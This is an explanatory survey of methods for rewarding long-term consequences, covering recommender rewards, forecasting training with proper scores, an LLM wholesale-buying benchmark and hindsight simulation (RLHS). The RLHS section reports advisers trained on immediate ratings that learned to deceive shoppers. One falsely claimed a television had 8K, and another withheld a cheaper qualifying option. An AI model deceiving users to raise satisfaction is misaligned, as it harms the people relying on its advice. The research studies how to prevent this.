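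In early work on recommender systems, researchers set the rewards by hand. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes FeedRec, whose reward is a weighted sum of clicks (weight 1.0), continued scrolling (0.005) and the reciprocal of the time until the next visit (0.005). Zou and colleagues trained and tested it on 17 days of shopping logs, without live users. They estimated that the combined reward would produce 4.0 clicks per session, compared with 2.6 for a version that rewarded only clicks. But giving too much weight to scrolling or return visits reduced clicks, and the designer had to find the right balance by trial and error.

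*PrefRec* instead learns the rewards from comparisons between user histories. The data come from about 100,000 users of a short-video platform, who received more than 25 million recommendations over several months. The method has four steps:

1. A formula gives each session a level from 0 to 5 by dividing its length by the user's average, rounding down and capping the result at 5. If a user averages 10 requests for videos per session, a session of 25 gets level 2 and one of 9 gets level 0. A similar formula covers the frequency of visits, so a user who usually returns after 24 hours gets level 3 for returning after 8.
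2. A program takes 20,000 pairs of histories, each 100 requests long, and prefers the history with the higher total.
3. A reward model learns to predict these preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula, as in the experiments with video clips, and gives every recommendation its own reward.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a recommendation policy on these rewards, using the recorded histories.

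The test gave more weight to recorded sessions in which the new policy would probably have made the same recommendations. By this estimate, PrefRec's average level on the 0–5 scale was 0.42 for session length and 1.77 for visit frequency. The best alternative algorithms scored 0.35 and 1.14, and a policy that imitated the recorded recommendations scored 0.32 and 0.64.

The paper's full title refers to human preferences, but a script supplied all the labels. The experiments therefore test whether a model can spread the result of a formula over many steps, not whether it can learn what people think of a history. The script would also label a history as better if the person watched more because they were on holiday, whatever the platform had recommended. The experiments did not test the policy on live users, whose reactions to unfamiliar recommendations could differ from anything in the records.

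The discount factor was only 0.9, so a reward 100 requests away has about 0.00003 of its full weight. The policy can account for effects beyond the next few dozen requests only through the reward model, which may have learned which recommendations tend to precede heavier use.

### Downstream rewards at Pinterest

Pinterest, where people browse and save images, has tested a related idea on its users. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, first looked for behaviour that predicts more regular use. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them were active on at least three days in each of the next two. Given one person who would become more active and one who would not, a model that used a single day's behaviour from between the two periods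 identified which was which 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Raw click counts predicted heavier use, mainly because people who see more Pins also click more. When the researchers divided clicks by the number of Pins shown, a rate above the user's own recent average predicted lighter use. Saves predicted heavier use on both measures, as did moving from one Pin to related ones. After the same correction, lightly touching on many topics predicted lighter use, while exploring several topics in depth still predicted heavier use.

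They turned these findings into three kinds of *downstream reward*, which credis a recommendation with what the user does afterwards. The first rewards a Pin for later actions in the same session, such as saves and downloads, with a discount for each step. With γ = 0.9 and a weight of 1 for each action, a Pin followed by a save at the second step and a download at the fifth would earn 0.9 + 0.66 = 1.56. The second penalises Pins that people open and abandon almost at once. The third rewards engagement with Pins unlike any of the user's established interests.

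Pinterest did not use reinforcement learning for this. For the first two rewards, its ranking model learns to predict the reward along with immediate actions, and the service ranks Pins by a weighted sum of the predictions. For the third, the engineers doubled the weight of the relevant training examples. Each experiment on the home page used 1.5% of traffic for about a month:

| Reward | Change in successful sessions | Change in total time spent |
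|---|---|---|
| Later actions in the session | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for Pins quickly abandoned | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

The first reward also increased weekly users by 0.1%. A gain of 0.36% is fewer than four extra successful sessions per thousand, though even small changes matter to a large company. The company measured these gains itself, and it counts a session as successful if the user opens even one Pin or runs one search.

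Wang and colleagues first applied the penalty to every Pin that a user closed within a second without doing anything further. Overall figures for the home page improved, but over a longer period less active users began to use Pinterest less, and the change drew activity away from other parts of the service. For those users, a view of just over half a second was often a sign of real interest. When the limit was half a second for them and one second for the most active users, the trends were positive for both groups. A monthly average would have hidden the problem, and a month is far too short to detect a reversal like the one Facebook saw after two years.

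### Delayed consequences in a simulated business

In a simulator, designers can run a policy to the end and observe the late result directly. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, in which a language model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 simulated days. The model starts a new conversation each morning and can learn about earlier days only from the business records and its own notes.

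Many of the buyer's mistakes take weeks to show up. When a shelf is empty, the records omit customers who left without buying, so demand looks lower than it is. If a shop sold 9 kg but the shelf was empty for 8 of its 16 opening hours, true demand was probably nearer 18 kg. In some versions, restaurants that receive short deliveries also reduce their later orders. The buyer can arrange automatic emergency purchases to protect the restaurants, but these cost about two and a half times the wholesale price and use up cash.

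Bansal and colleagues tested 16 models on six businesses under three sets of conditions, for a total of 859 scored runs. For comparison, they also tested a fixed rule that orders from recent sales and never adapts, a program based on expert practice, and a planner that knows the future:

| Buyer | Average profit over 90 days |
|---|---|
| Planner that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Expert program | $10,795 |
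| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna (lowest of the 16 models) | −$8,667 |

Only three models beat the fixed rule on average, and none did so reliably. The models often described a problem in writing but didn't act on it. Bansal and colleagues studied nine of them more closely and found 136 cases where a model had written down a demand forecast. In 107 of these, it stocked less than 60% of the forecast. In 50 cases after serious shortages, two of the best models wrote that they should order more, but they did so only eight times. When the researchers replayed those cases with the orders described in the notes, the results improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

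The same gap appeared with customer losses. In 323 runs where short deliveries drove customers away, the models wrote down this connection 69 times, but only 12 of those times did they protect all their customers within the next three days. Better prediction of late results would not have been enough in such cases, because the model had already written down the right explanation.

Bansal and colleagues also tried to train an open model, but their first attempt used a short-term proxy that failed. They rewarded the model each morning for good restocking decisions on a single product, onions. The daily scores rose, but the value of the whole business after 90 days fell, by an amount the paper does not give. The reward left out several connections between decisions. Products on the same truck share a minimum order, below which the supplier charges a fee, and they compete for the same cash. Yesterday's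 stock also affects how much will spoil tomorrow. The onion score encouraged large orders, and in early prototypes the warehouse had to refuse up to 306 cases in a quarter for lack of space.

Their solution was to reward the final result but make it easier to trace to particular decisions. They restored a recorded run to a morning between day 60 and day 85 and had the model finish the quarter four times. The past and all later random events were the same each time, so differences in profit came from the model's decisions after that morning. A continuation scored 1 if it made more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise. Training then used

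(score − average score) / average score

If one continuation in four succeeded, it received (1 − 0.25)/0.25 = +3 and the others −1.

Using profit in dollars worked less well, apparently because of how it treated crashes. A run that ended in a technical error counted as a loss of about $65,000. If the other three runs finished $45,000 above that, each received a large positive signal of about +15, even if all three had done worse than the original run. Training then reinforced mediocre behaviour, and the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69%, compared with 94% under the simpler score. The two training methods also differed in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not certain.

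The model trained with the simpler score lost $4,495 on average on a business it had not seen, compared with $5,984 before training. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could be due to chance. The model's behaviour changed more clearly. It withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times per quarter instead of 5.8, and it lost more than $10,000 in one of twelve quarters instead of three. But it kept too little stock to support this protection and spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, nearly three times as much as GPT-6 Astra.

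### Long-term engagement is still engagement

The wholesaler's goal was profit over the quarter, so grading the whole quarter was the right correction to the onion score. A recommender system that maximises visits over six months is also less short-sighted than one that maximises clicks today, and it gains less from showing clickbait that drives people away. But visits still measure engagement, and even a perfect forecast of them would not measure what readers gain. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) treats the engagement and the utility that a policy produces as separate quantities.

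Suppose one version of a news service brings a reader back 20 times a month, and each visit is worth 0.1 to them. Another version brings them back 12 times a month, and each visit is worth 0.5. The total monthly value is 2 for the first version and 6 for the second, but a system that maximises visits chooses the first, no matter how long its horizon is.

Return visits may be better evidence of value than clicks, because people usually think more about whether to come back than about the next item in a feed. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) therefore infers how useful content was from when people return, using temporal point processes, which are statistical models of the timing of events. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) describes a related model, in which a person visits more often when the usefulness of recent recommendations exceeds a threshold and less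 often when it falls short. With only this rule, visits to a good service would increase forever, so the model adds a level of interest that declines with heavy use. A few days without a visit may then mean that the user has had enough for now rather than that the recommendations were bad.

Such inferences depend on why people return. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, users open an app only if they expect to gain from it, so a return visit shows that the expected gain is not negative, but not how large it is. Real users also return out of habit, or because their friends use the same service. A news system rewarded for return visits will count all of these as success, and a longer horizon gives it time to increase its reward by strengthening the habit. The service needs other evidence to find out whether the visits are worth anything to the reader.

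## Predicting long-term consequences

Researchers have tried two ways of training systems to predict slow consequences, such as the effect of a parking charge on a town's shops. The first is to train a forecaster on other events whose outcomes are already known or soon will be, in the hope that the skill carries over. The second is to simulate the consequences of a piece of advice and show them to the evaluator before asking for a judgment.

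### Scoring a probability

Forecasts of uncertain events have to be probabilities, and a single outcome cannot show whether a probability was right. A forecaster who gave the shops a 70% chance of surviving was not necessarily wrong if they closed. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, which is the squared error

(p − z)²

where p is the probability given to the event, and z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

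Suppose that the true chance is 0.7. The expected score is then 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p², which simplifies to 0.21 + (p − 0.7)². The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecaster can avoid it. Any departure from 0.7 adds to it. The table compares this with a simpler measure, the plain distance between p and z:

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected distance |
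|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A system trained to reduce the plain distance between its forecast and the outcome would learn to claim certainty. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if reporting the true probability gives a better expected score than any other report. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the *log score*, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Giving 99% to an event that doesn't happen results in a loss of 0.98 on the Brier score, where the worst possible loss is 1, but 4.6 on the log score, where the loss has no limit.

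A proper score rewards a forecaster both for knowing more about the event and for stating uncertainty accurately. Researchers often measure the second separately. A forecaster is *well calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. To compute the *expected calibration error*, researchers sort forecasts into bands, such as 60–70%, and average the gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies.

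### Questions from old news

In a proper score, designers have a reward function that needs no human judgment, once they have enough questions with known answers. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, make such questions out of old news. They work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company with a platform for generating data of this kind. Their method has five steps:

1. A program freezes a collection of news articles at a certain date. It leaves out articles whose publication time is missing or unclear.
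2. Using only the frozen articles, it writes a yes-or-no question about an event that should be settled after that date.
3. A second language model, the resolver, reads later articles and determines whether the event happened. If it can't tell with high confidence, the program discards the question.
4. The forecaster reads only material from before the date, reasons about the question and gives a probability.
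5. Training rewards the forecaster with the log score.

The outcomes are recorded before training begins, so the system does not have to wait for them. A question writer who knew the future could leak answers into the questions by choosing events because they turned out to be interesting, so the program writes questions from the frozen articles alone. The resolver never sees the forecasts, so the forecaster can't influence it with a persuasive argument. The questions may still be biased, because an event that fails to happen can leave no article behind. If the resolver discards many questions about such events, the rest will contain too many events that did happen.

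The internet text used to first train the forecaster could also have included reports of an event. Turtel and colleagues used only events that, by their account, happened after the model's training data ended. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions dated from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested it on 500 later questions from the same program and on 293 from Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions.

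| Forecaster | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.22 | 0.243 | 0.17 |
| The same, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.23 | 0.248 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.19 | 0.226 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.10 | 0.198 | 0.06 |

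Training cut the Brier score on Metaculus by 27% and roughly halved the calibration error. The trained model also beat an untrained one with seven times as many parameters. Before training, however, the model did barely better than answering 50% every time, probably because it was overconfident, and some of the improvement must come from learning to hedge.

### Questions about tomorrow

The surest way to prevent leaks is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this every day. It collects upcoming events from 72 websites and uses templates to turn them into yes-or-no questions. A language model then removes questions that are unimportant, unsafe to publish, or impossible to settle objectively, which leaves about 2,000 a day. The system groups similar questions and keeps 500, balanced across subjects.

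At eight in the evening, the forecaster searches the web at least once for each question and gives a probability. It makes four separate attempts per question, and the system stores each one in full, including the searches and reasoning. At half past eight the next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, adds rewards to the stored attempts and updates the model. The reward is the negative Brier score. An attempt that doesn't end in a valid probability gets −1, the lowest possible reward.

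On average, 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable outcome at the scheduled time, because the website was late to publish it or the event was postponed or cancelled. Han and colleagues discarded these questions, which left about 320 a day.

They trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days and tested each day's version of each model on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day, while the Brier score and the calibration error fell. All three models also improved on questions in other formats, such as choosing from a long list or predicting a price, although they had trained only on yes-or-no questions. This suggests the models learned something more general than how to answer one kind of question.

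It is less clear what the forecasting models learned. They could consult prediction markets, where the odds reflect the collective forecast of people betting on future events. A model can improve its score by learning to find and copy those odds, but that would not help a council forecast the effects of a parking charge that nobody is betting on. Han and colleagues leave the influence of these markets as an open question. Many of the events are also in the very near future. One question is whether tomorrow's highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F, and to forecast that well, a model mainly needs to find the weather report.

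### Forecasting the same event several times

An event that takes months to resolve can provide more than one training example. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model forecast the same event on several dates before it is settled, and score each forecast against the outcome. They use 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, which yield 3,965 forecasts for training.

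The model, GLM-4.5-Air, searches a dated news archive, reads articles and runs calculations before it gives a probability for each possible outcome. The search tool returns only articles published by the date of the forecast. To guard against memorised answers, Ye and colleagues trained the model only on events after July 2025, by which time its developers had already released it. This is a stricter precaution than relying on a stated cutoff date for the training data.

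The tests used events from March to May 2026. The Brier scores below sum the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so they are higher than Brier scores for yes-or-no questions and cannot be compared with them.

| Forecaster | Accuracy, Forecast-Dojo | Brier score, Forecast-Dojo | Accuracy, FutureX | Brier score, FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
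| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |

Training on several dates per event instead of one helped most with early forecasts, which matter most for long-term consequences. The Brier score improved by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

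A forecast can be poor because the forecaster missed relevant evidence or misjudged the evidence it had. To separate these causes, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and gave both sets to several models that could not search. The trained model's articles improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016, depending on which model read them. Given the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was better than the untrained model's by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from judging evidence better.

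One result is a warning about how easily training can spoil a proper score. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a question and rewards each according to how far its score exceeds the group's average. The standard version then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose that an event has a true chance of 0.7 and that the sampled forecasts lie close to 0.7. Raising a forecast by a small amount d improves its Brier score by about 0.6d if the event happens and worsens it by about 1.4d if it doesn't. This imbalance is what keeps an honest forecaster at 0.7, and dividing by the standard deviation removes it. By the formula in the paper, training then pulls the forecasts towards

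(0.7/0.6) / (0.7/0.6 + 0.3/1.4) ≈ 0.84

and once they get there, the same calculation gives an even higher figure. In the experiments, models trained with the division did become overconfident. Their accuracy stayed about the same, so a designer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed. Ye and colleagues, like Turtel and colleagues, left the division out.

Even the best version was still well behind the collective human forecast. Its log score was 0.40 worse, compared with 0.73 worse before training.

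### Rewards before the outcome is known

Outcomes are slow to arrive and noisy, because a careless forecaster can be lucky. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards the quality of the forecaster's research instead of the outcome, so training doesn't have to wait for the event. The forecaster works in stages. After each one, it condenses its findings into a note with its current probability, the evidence so far and what to look up next, then starts afresh from that note.

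A language model without access to the outcome grades every stage on five things: the choice of searches, the handling of evidence, the reasoning, the basis for the probability, and the accuracy of the note. Each has three criteria worth 0 to 2 points apiece, and the reward is the share of points earned, as with the rubrics for medical answers. But if the grader finds a serious fault, such as an invented fact, the reward is −1 regardless of the points.

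Chai and colleagues started from a 35-billion-parameter model and tested it on 126 Polymarket questions that closed in late August and early September 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.221 | 69.8% |
| With the note-taking tool | 0.193 | 71.4% |
| Also trained on examples of its use | 0.162 | 77.8% |
| Also trained on rubric rewards (PPO) | 0.147 | 77.0% |
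| Also trained on rubric rewards (GRPO) | 0.160 | 77.0% |
| Market odds | 0.134 | 81.7% |

PPO and GRPO are two reinforcement learning algorithms. The PPO version beat much larger models, including the one that had graded it, which had a Brier score of 0.174 with ordinary search tools. All 26 of the PPO version's forecasts with at least 90% confidence were correct. But most of the improvement over the original model came from the notes and worked examples, before any rubric rewards. The rubric rewards lowered the Brier score by a further 0.015 under one algorithm and 0.002 under the other, which are small differences for a test of 126 questions. When Chai and colleagues used the rubric without the notes, GRPO improved on the original model, while PPO reduced its accuracy to 65.1%.

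Chai and colleagues examined 150 attempts at 30 forecasting questions and found that forecasters with errors in their research predicted the right outcome about as often as those without. They take this as proof that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of research. It could equally mean that the errors on their list have little effect on the forecast, in which case a reward for avoiding them would achieve little. Thirty questions are too few to tell which explanation is right. A designer who uses such a list as a rubric should still check it against outcomes from time to time.

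### What resolved questions leave out

All these methods need questions that somebody can settle, such as whether a court will rule by June. Whether a parking charge will make the town centre more pleasant has no clear answer, but designers can break it into questions that do, about shop closures, visitor numbers and survey results. Someone has to choose those questions, and anything they leave out has no influence on the reward.

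The events also resolve quickly. Han and colleagues use a horizon of one day, Turtel and colleagues use horizons from days to several weeks, and Ye and colleagues drew all their training forecasts from a seven-month period. A forecaster can be well calibrated over three weeks and badly calibrated over five years, and checking new five-year forecasts would take five years. Old news could supply longer horizons, but only if the outcomes were not in the model's training data, which rules out most of the past for a recently trained model.

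A more basic limit is that an accurate forecast of what will happen can be a poor guide to what an action would cause. Suppose that struggling towns are more likely to introduce parking charges because they need the money. Among 100 towns with charges, 60 were already struggling, and among 100 towns without them, 20 were. Shops close in 60% of struggling towns and 10% of healthy ones, with or without charges. Shops will then close in 40 of the towns with charges (0.6 × 60 + 0.1 × 40) and 20 of the towns without (0.6 × 20 + 0.1 × 80). A forecaster that knows only whether a town has charges should predict 40% and 20%. These predictions are perfectly calibrated and get the best score possible with that information, but a council that treats them as advice will wrongly conclude that charges double the risk.

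More information about each town would reduce the error, since a forecaster that knows which towns are struggling would give the same answer with or without charges. But the reward doesn't measure this error directly, because each town either introduces the charge or doesn't, and only one of the two forecasts the council needs can be scored against an outcome. Randomised trials would test both forecasts, and surrogates could shorten the wait for results, but few towns will let their parking policy be assigned at random.

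In the training data, the forecast also has no influence on the event. Once a council starts acting on forecasts, it may drop the charge in response to a prediction that the shops will close.

### Foresight and hindsight

The consequences of a system's advice depend on what the person does with it, and people usually rate advice before they know how it worked out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this is a flaw in ordinary RLHF, because a person's rating at the end of a conversation rests on a prediction of how things will go, which the adviser has just influenced. They propose *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), in which a model simulates what happens after the conversation and the evaluator sees the result before choosing the better adviser.

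They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation. Let s be a possible state of the world, and U(s) the utility the person can expect if s is the true state, given what they will do after the conversation. Then

foresight value = Σ b(s) U(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) U(s)

where b(s) is the probability the person gives to s after the conversation, and w(s) is the probability that a separate *world model* gives it. A world model is a system that predicts what happens next, in this case a language model.

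Suppose that a customer needs a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture), and the details available to the adviser don't give the resolution of the cheapest set. A suitable purchase is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. The world model gives the set a 10% chance of having 8K. If the adviser falsely claims that it does, the customer becomes 95% sure and buys it:

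foresight value = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90

hindsight value = 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × (−1) = −0.80

If the adviser admits that it doesn't know, the customer buys nothing, and both values are 0. A system that maximises foresight value therefore learns to make the false claim, and one that maximises hindsight value learns not to.

The adviser gains nothing by raising false hopes because its words change b but not w. Designers can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's input. The words then affect the simulated outcome only through the customer's decision. According to Liang and colleagues, this holds even when the world model is inaccurate, since its errors don't depend on what the adviser said.

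By that argument, the adviser no longer has an incentive to mislead, but it can still have incentives to exploit the simulator. If the world model wrongly gave unlabelled televisions a 90% chance of having 8K, buying one would have a hindsight value of +0.80, and the adviser would learn to recommend them. Customers would then end up with the wrong television even if everything the adviser told them was honest. The evaluator also sees the conversation, not just the outcome, so the adviser can still earn some credit for a charming manner.

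The simulation doesn't have to run forever. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after N steps changes the comparison between two advisers by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50, out of a possible total of 10. Capturing slower effects requires a higher γ and therefore a longer simulation. The bound also assumes that the simulated steps are correct.

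### Three advice tasks

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each task, the user chooses one of three options, or none. Every option has a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution or a restaurant's gluten-free menu, and each feature may be present, absent or unspecified. The user has a firm requirement and sometimes also wants to pay as little as possible. Only the adviser sees the full details, so the user has to ask about them.

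During training, Llama-3.1-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, played the user, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations, so no people took part. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 of these choices for training and 1,000 for validation, and used another 1,200 examples for testing. The advisers were two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

The measure of true utility is 0 for choosing nothing and −1 for choosing an option that fails the requirement. For a suitable option, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable item costs $400 and the customer buys one for $500, the score is 400/500 = 0.8.

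Under *partial hindsight*, the evaluator learns only how the chosen option turned out. Under *oracle hindsight*, the evaluator gets the full information. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
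| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct training on the choices | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct training on the choices | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. Users gave the resulting adviser nearly perfect ratings, but it was far worse than having no adviser, because its utility was negative and a customer who buys nothing scores 0. In one conversation, it told a customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution when its information didn't specify the resolution, and the customer bought it. The adviser trained with partial hindsight recommended the cheapest television that did have 8K, at $1,438. The same pattern appeared with Llama-3-8B on restaurants and courses.

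Hindsight made the adviser useful, but its utility of 0.18 was far below the 1 that a customer gets by buying the cheapest suitable item. This may be partly because an evaluator with partial hindsight doesn't know about the alternatives. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The adviser mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 model also qualified. The customer bought the $950 model, found that it met the requirement, and had no reason to complain. The utility was 770/950 = 0.81, so the loss was small, but the example shows that an adviser can still benefit from withholding options that the user never sees.

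### Human buyers and other tests

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online to see whether real people would respond the same way. Each received one of ten shopping scenarios and an adviser based on Llama-3-8B, trained with either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, got answers the adviser had generated beforehand, and decided whether to buy. They rated the adviser from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

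| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer either adviser. The differences in the other three rows are large and statistically clear, but they come from only ten scenarios in a study that took about five minutes. The purchases were also imaginary, so participants read that the television was unsuitable instead of finding out by using it.

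*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides further evidence of the problem, but not about the remedy. On the same shopping task, ordinary RLHF increased misleading but literally true statements by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%, while satisfaction also rose. The increases were below 10% on a more general set of questions, which suggests that the effect is unusually strong in the shopping task.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the training affected unrelated tasks. After training Llama-3-8B only on shopping, they ran it on standard tests of truthfulness and privacy:

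| Test | Before training | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in avoiding invented content (TrustLLM, average) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy in spotting invented answers (HaluEval) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Refusal to reveal private information (TrustLLM) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Change in answers to suit the user's preferences (TrustLLM, lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |

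Hindsight training gave the best result on every test, and training on immediate feedback usually made the model slightly worse. Several of the differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them, but they all favor hindsight training. An adviser that learns to deceive shoppers may become a little less truthful in general.

### How much depends on the simulator

The simulated consequences may be wrong. Liang and colleagues tested this by using Llama-2-7B, the adviser's own model, as the world model instead of one ten times its size. Utility after reinforcement learning fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 that immediate feedback produced. They also compared the large model's choices with those of people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants each, and the model preferred the same adviser as the majority in all ten. This is encouraging, but a model that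 agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about 5% of the time.

These checks are also easier than they look. A simulator can determine whether a television meets the requirement from little more than the product details, which already contain the answer. A simulator for the parking charge would have to predict how hundreds of shoppers and shopkeepers respond over several years, with no table of correct answers to compare its predictions with. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a model may not capture causes and effects in longer, multi-stage processes. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) also names long-term adaptation and rare, high-stakes failures as hard to simulate, and recommends constant checks against records of real events.

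Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of RLHS or a direct successor to it. Related research on simulated people suggests what a more demanding test might find. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) used language models to predict the preferences of individual evaluators. The models were right 45% of the time in one task and 50% in another, where guessing would give 33%, and examples of the evaluator's earlier judgments raised this by only one to three points. *TellOnce* (2026) compared simulated users of a coding assistant with five real ones. When the real user had corrected the assistant, the simulation identified the preference behind the correction about two thirds of the time. A designer might accept such errors in a simulated crowd, where some cancel out, but not when advising one person.

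A tutor's explanation should help a simulated student only if it addresses what the student has misunderstood. But according to *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), language models playing confused students changed their answers about equally often whether or not the feedback matched the misconception. Stronger models stopped simulating the misconception and solved the problem again. If a designer used these students to supply hindsight, they could appear to learn even when the tutor's explanations were irrelevant.

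Small errors also add up over a long simulation, because each simulated step starts from the results of the one before. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) suggests starting from a real conversation and simulating only a few turns. It also notes that an assistant trained this way may never learn strategies whose benefits come later, such as asking a clarifying question. Short simulations are more accurate but leave out the late consequences that hindsight feedback is meant to reveal. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) focuses on the simulated users themselves and tests whether they criticise an assistant at the same points in a conversation as real people do.

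The forecasters trained on real outcomes could in principle serve as better world models for RLHS. Their probabilities have at least been tested against events, whereas a general language model's account of the future may only sound plausible. But hindsight feedback depends on predicting what would happen if the person took the advice, and training on resolved events does not reliably teach that. A simulated buyer who takes home an unsuitable television can report the problem at once, but a simulated reader would have to report how a year of different news had changed their understanding of the world, and services keep no record of real readers' understanding to check that report against.

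## Selecting news

News services record almost everything their readers do, though they may not record what readers understand. They have to pick the next story in well under a second. Most of them score stories with a formula, and people at the company choose its weights. The formula acts as a reward function, even at companies that don't use reinforcement learning.

### How a service ranks its feed

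*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that Twitter (now X) receives about 400 million posts a day, of which a user reads a few hundred. The platform removes clearly illegal posts, picks a set of candidates for each user, and then ranks the candidates and places advertisements among them.

Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) explains the ranking using the example of a user called Juan. Since he last logged in, one friend has posted a photo of a spaniel and another a video of her morning run. A page he follows has published an article about viewing the Milky Way, and his cooking group has added four sourdough recipes. Juan chose to follow all of these sources, so the system has to predict which posts matter most to him.

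In practice, the system predicts what he will do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting, watching a video, and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A ranking formula then combines the predictions:

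score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of an action, and each w is the weight the company gives to that action.

The weights given to likes and replies can change which story ranks first. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose readers like story A with probability 0.10 and reply to it with probability 0.01. Story B annoys people, so they like it with probability 0.02 and reply with probability 0.02. If likes and replies both count as 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.04. If a reply counts as 27, A scores 0.37 and B scores 0.56. B ranks above A whenever a reply counts for more than eight likes.

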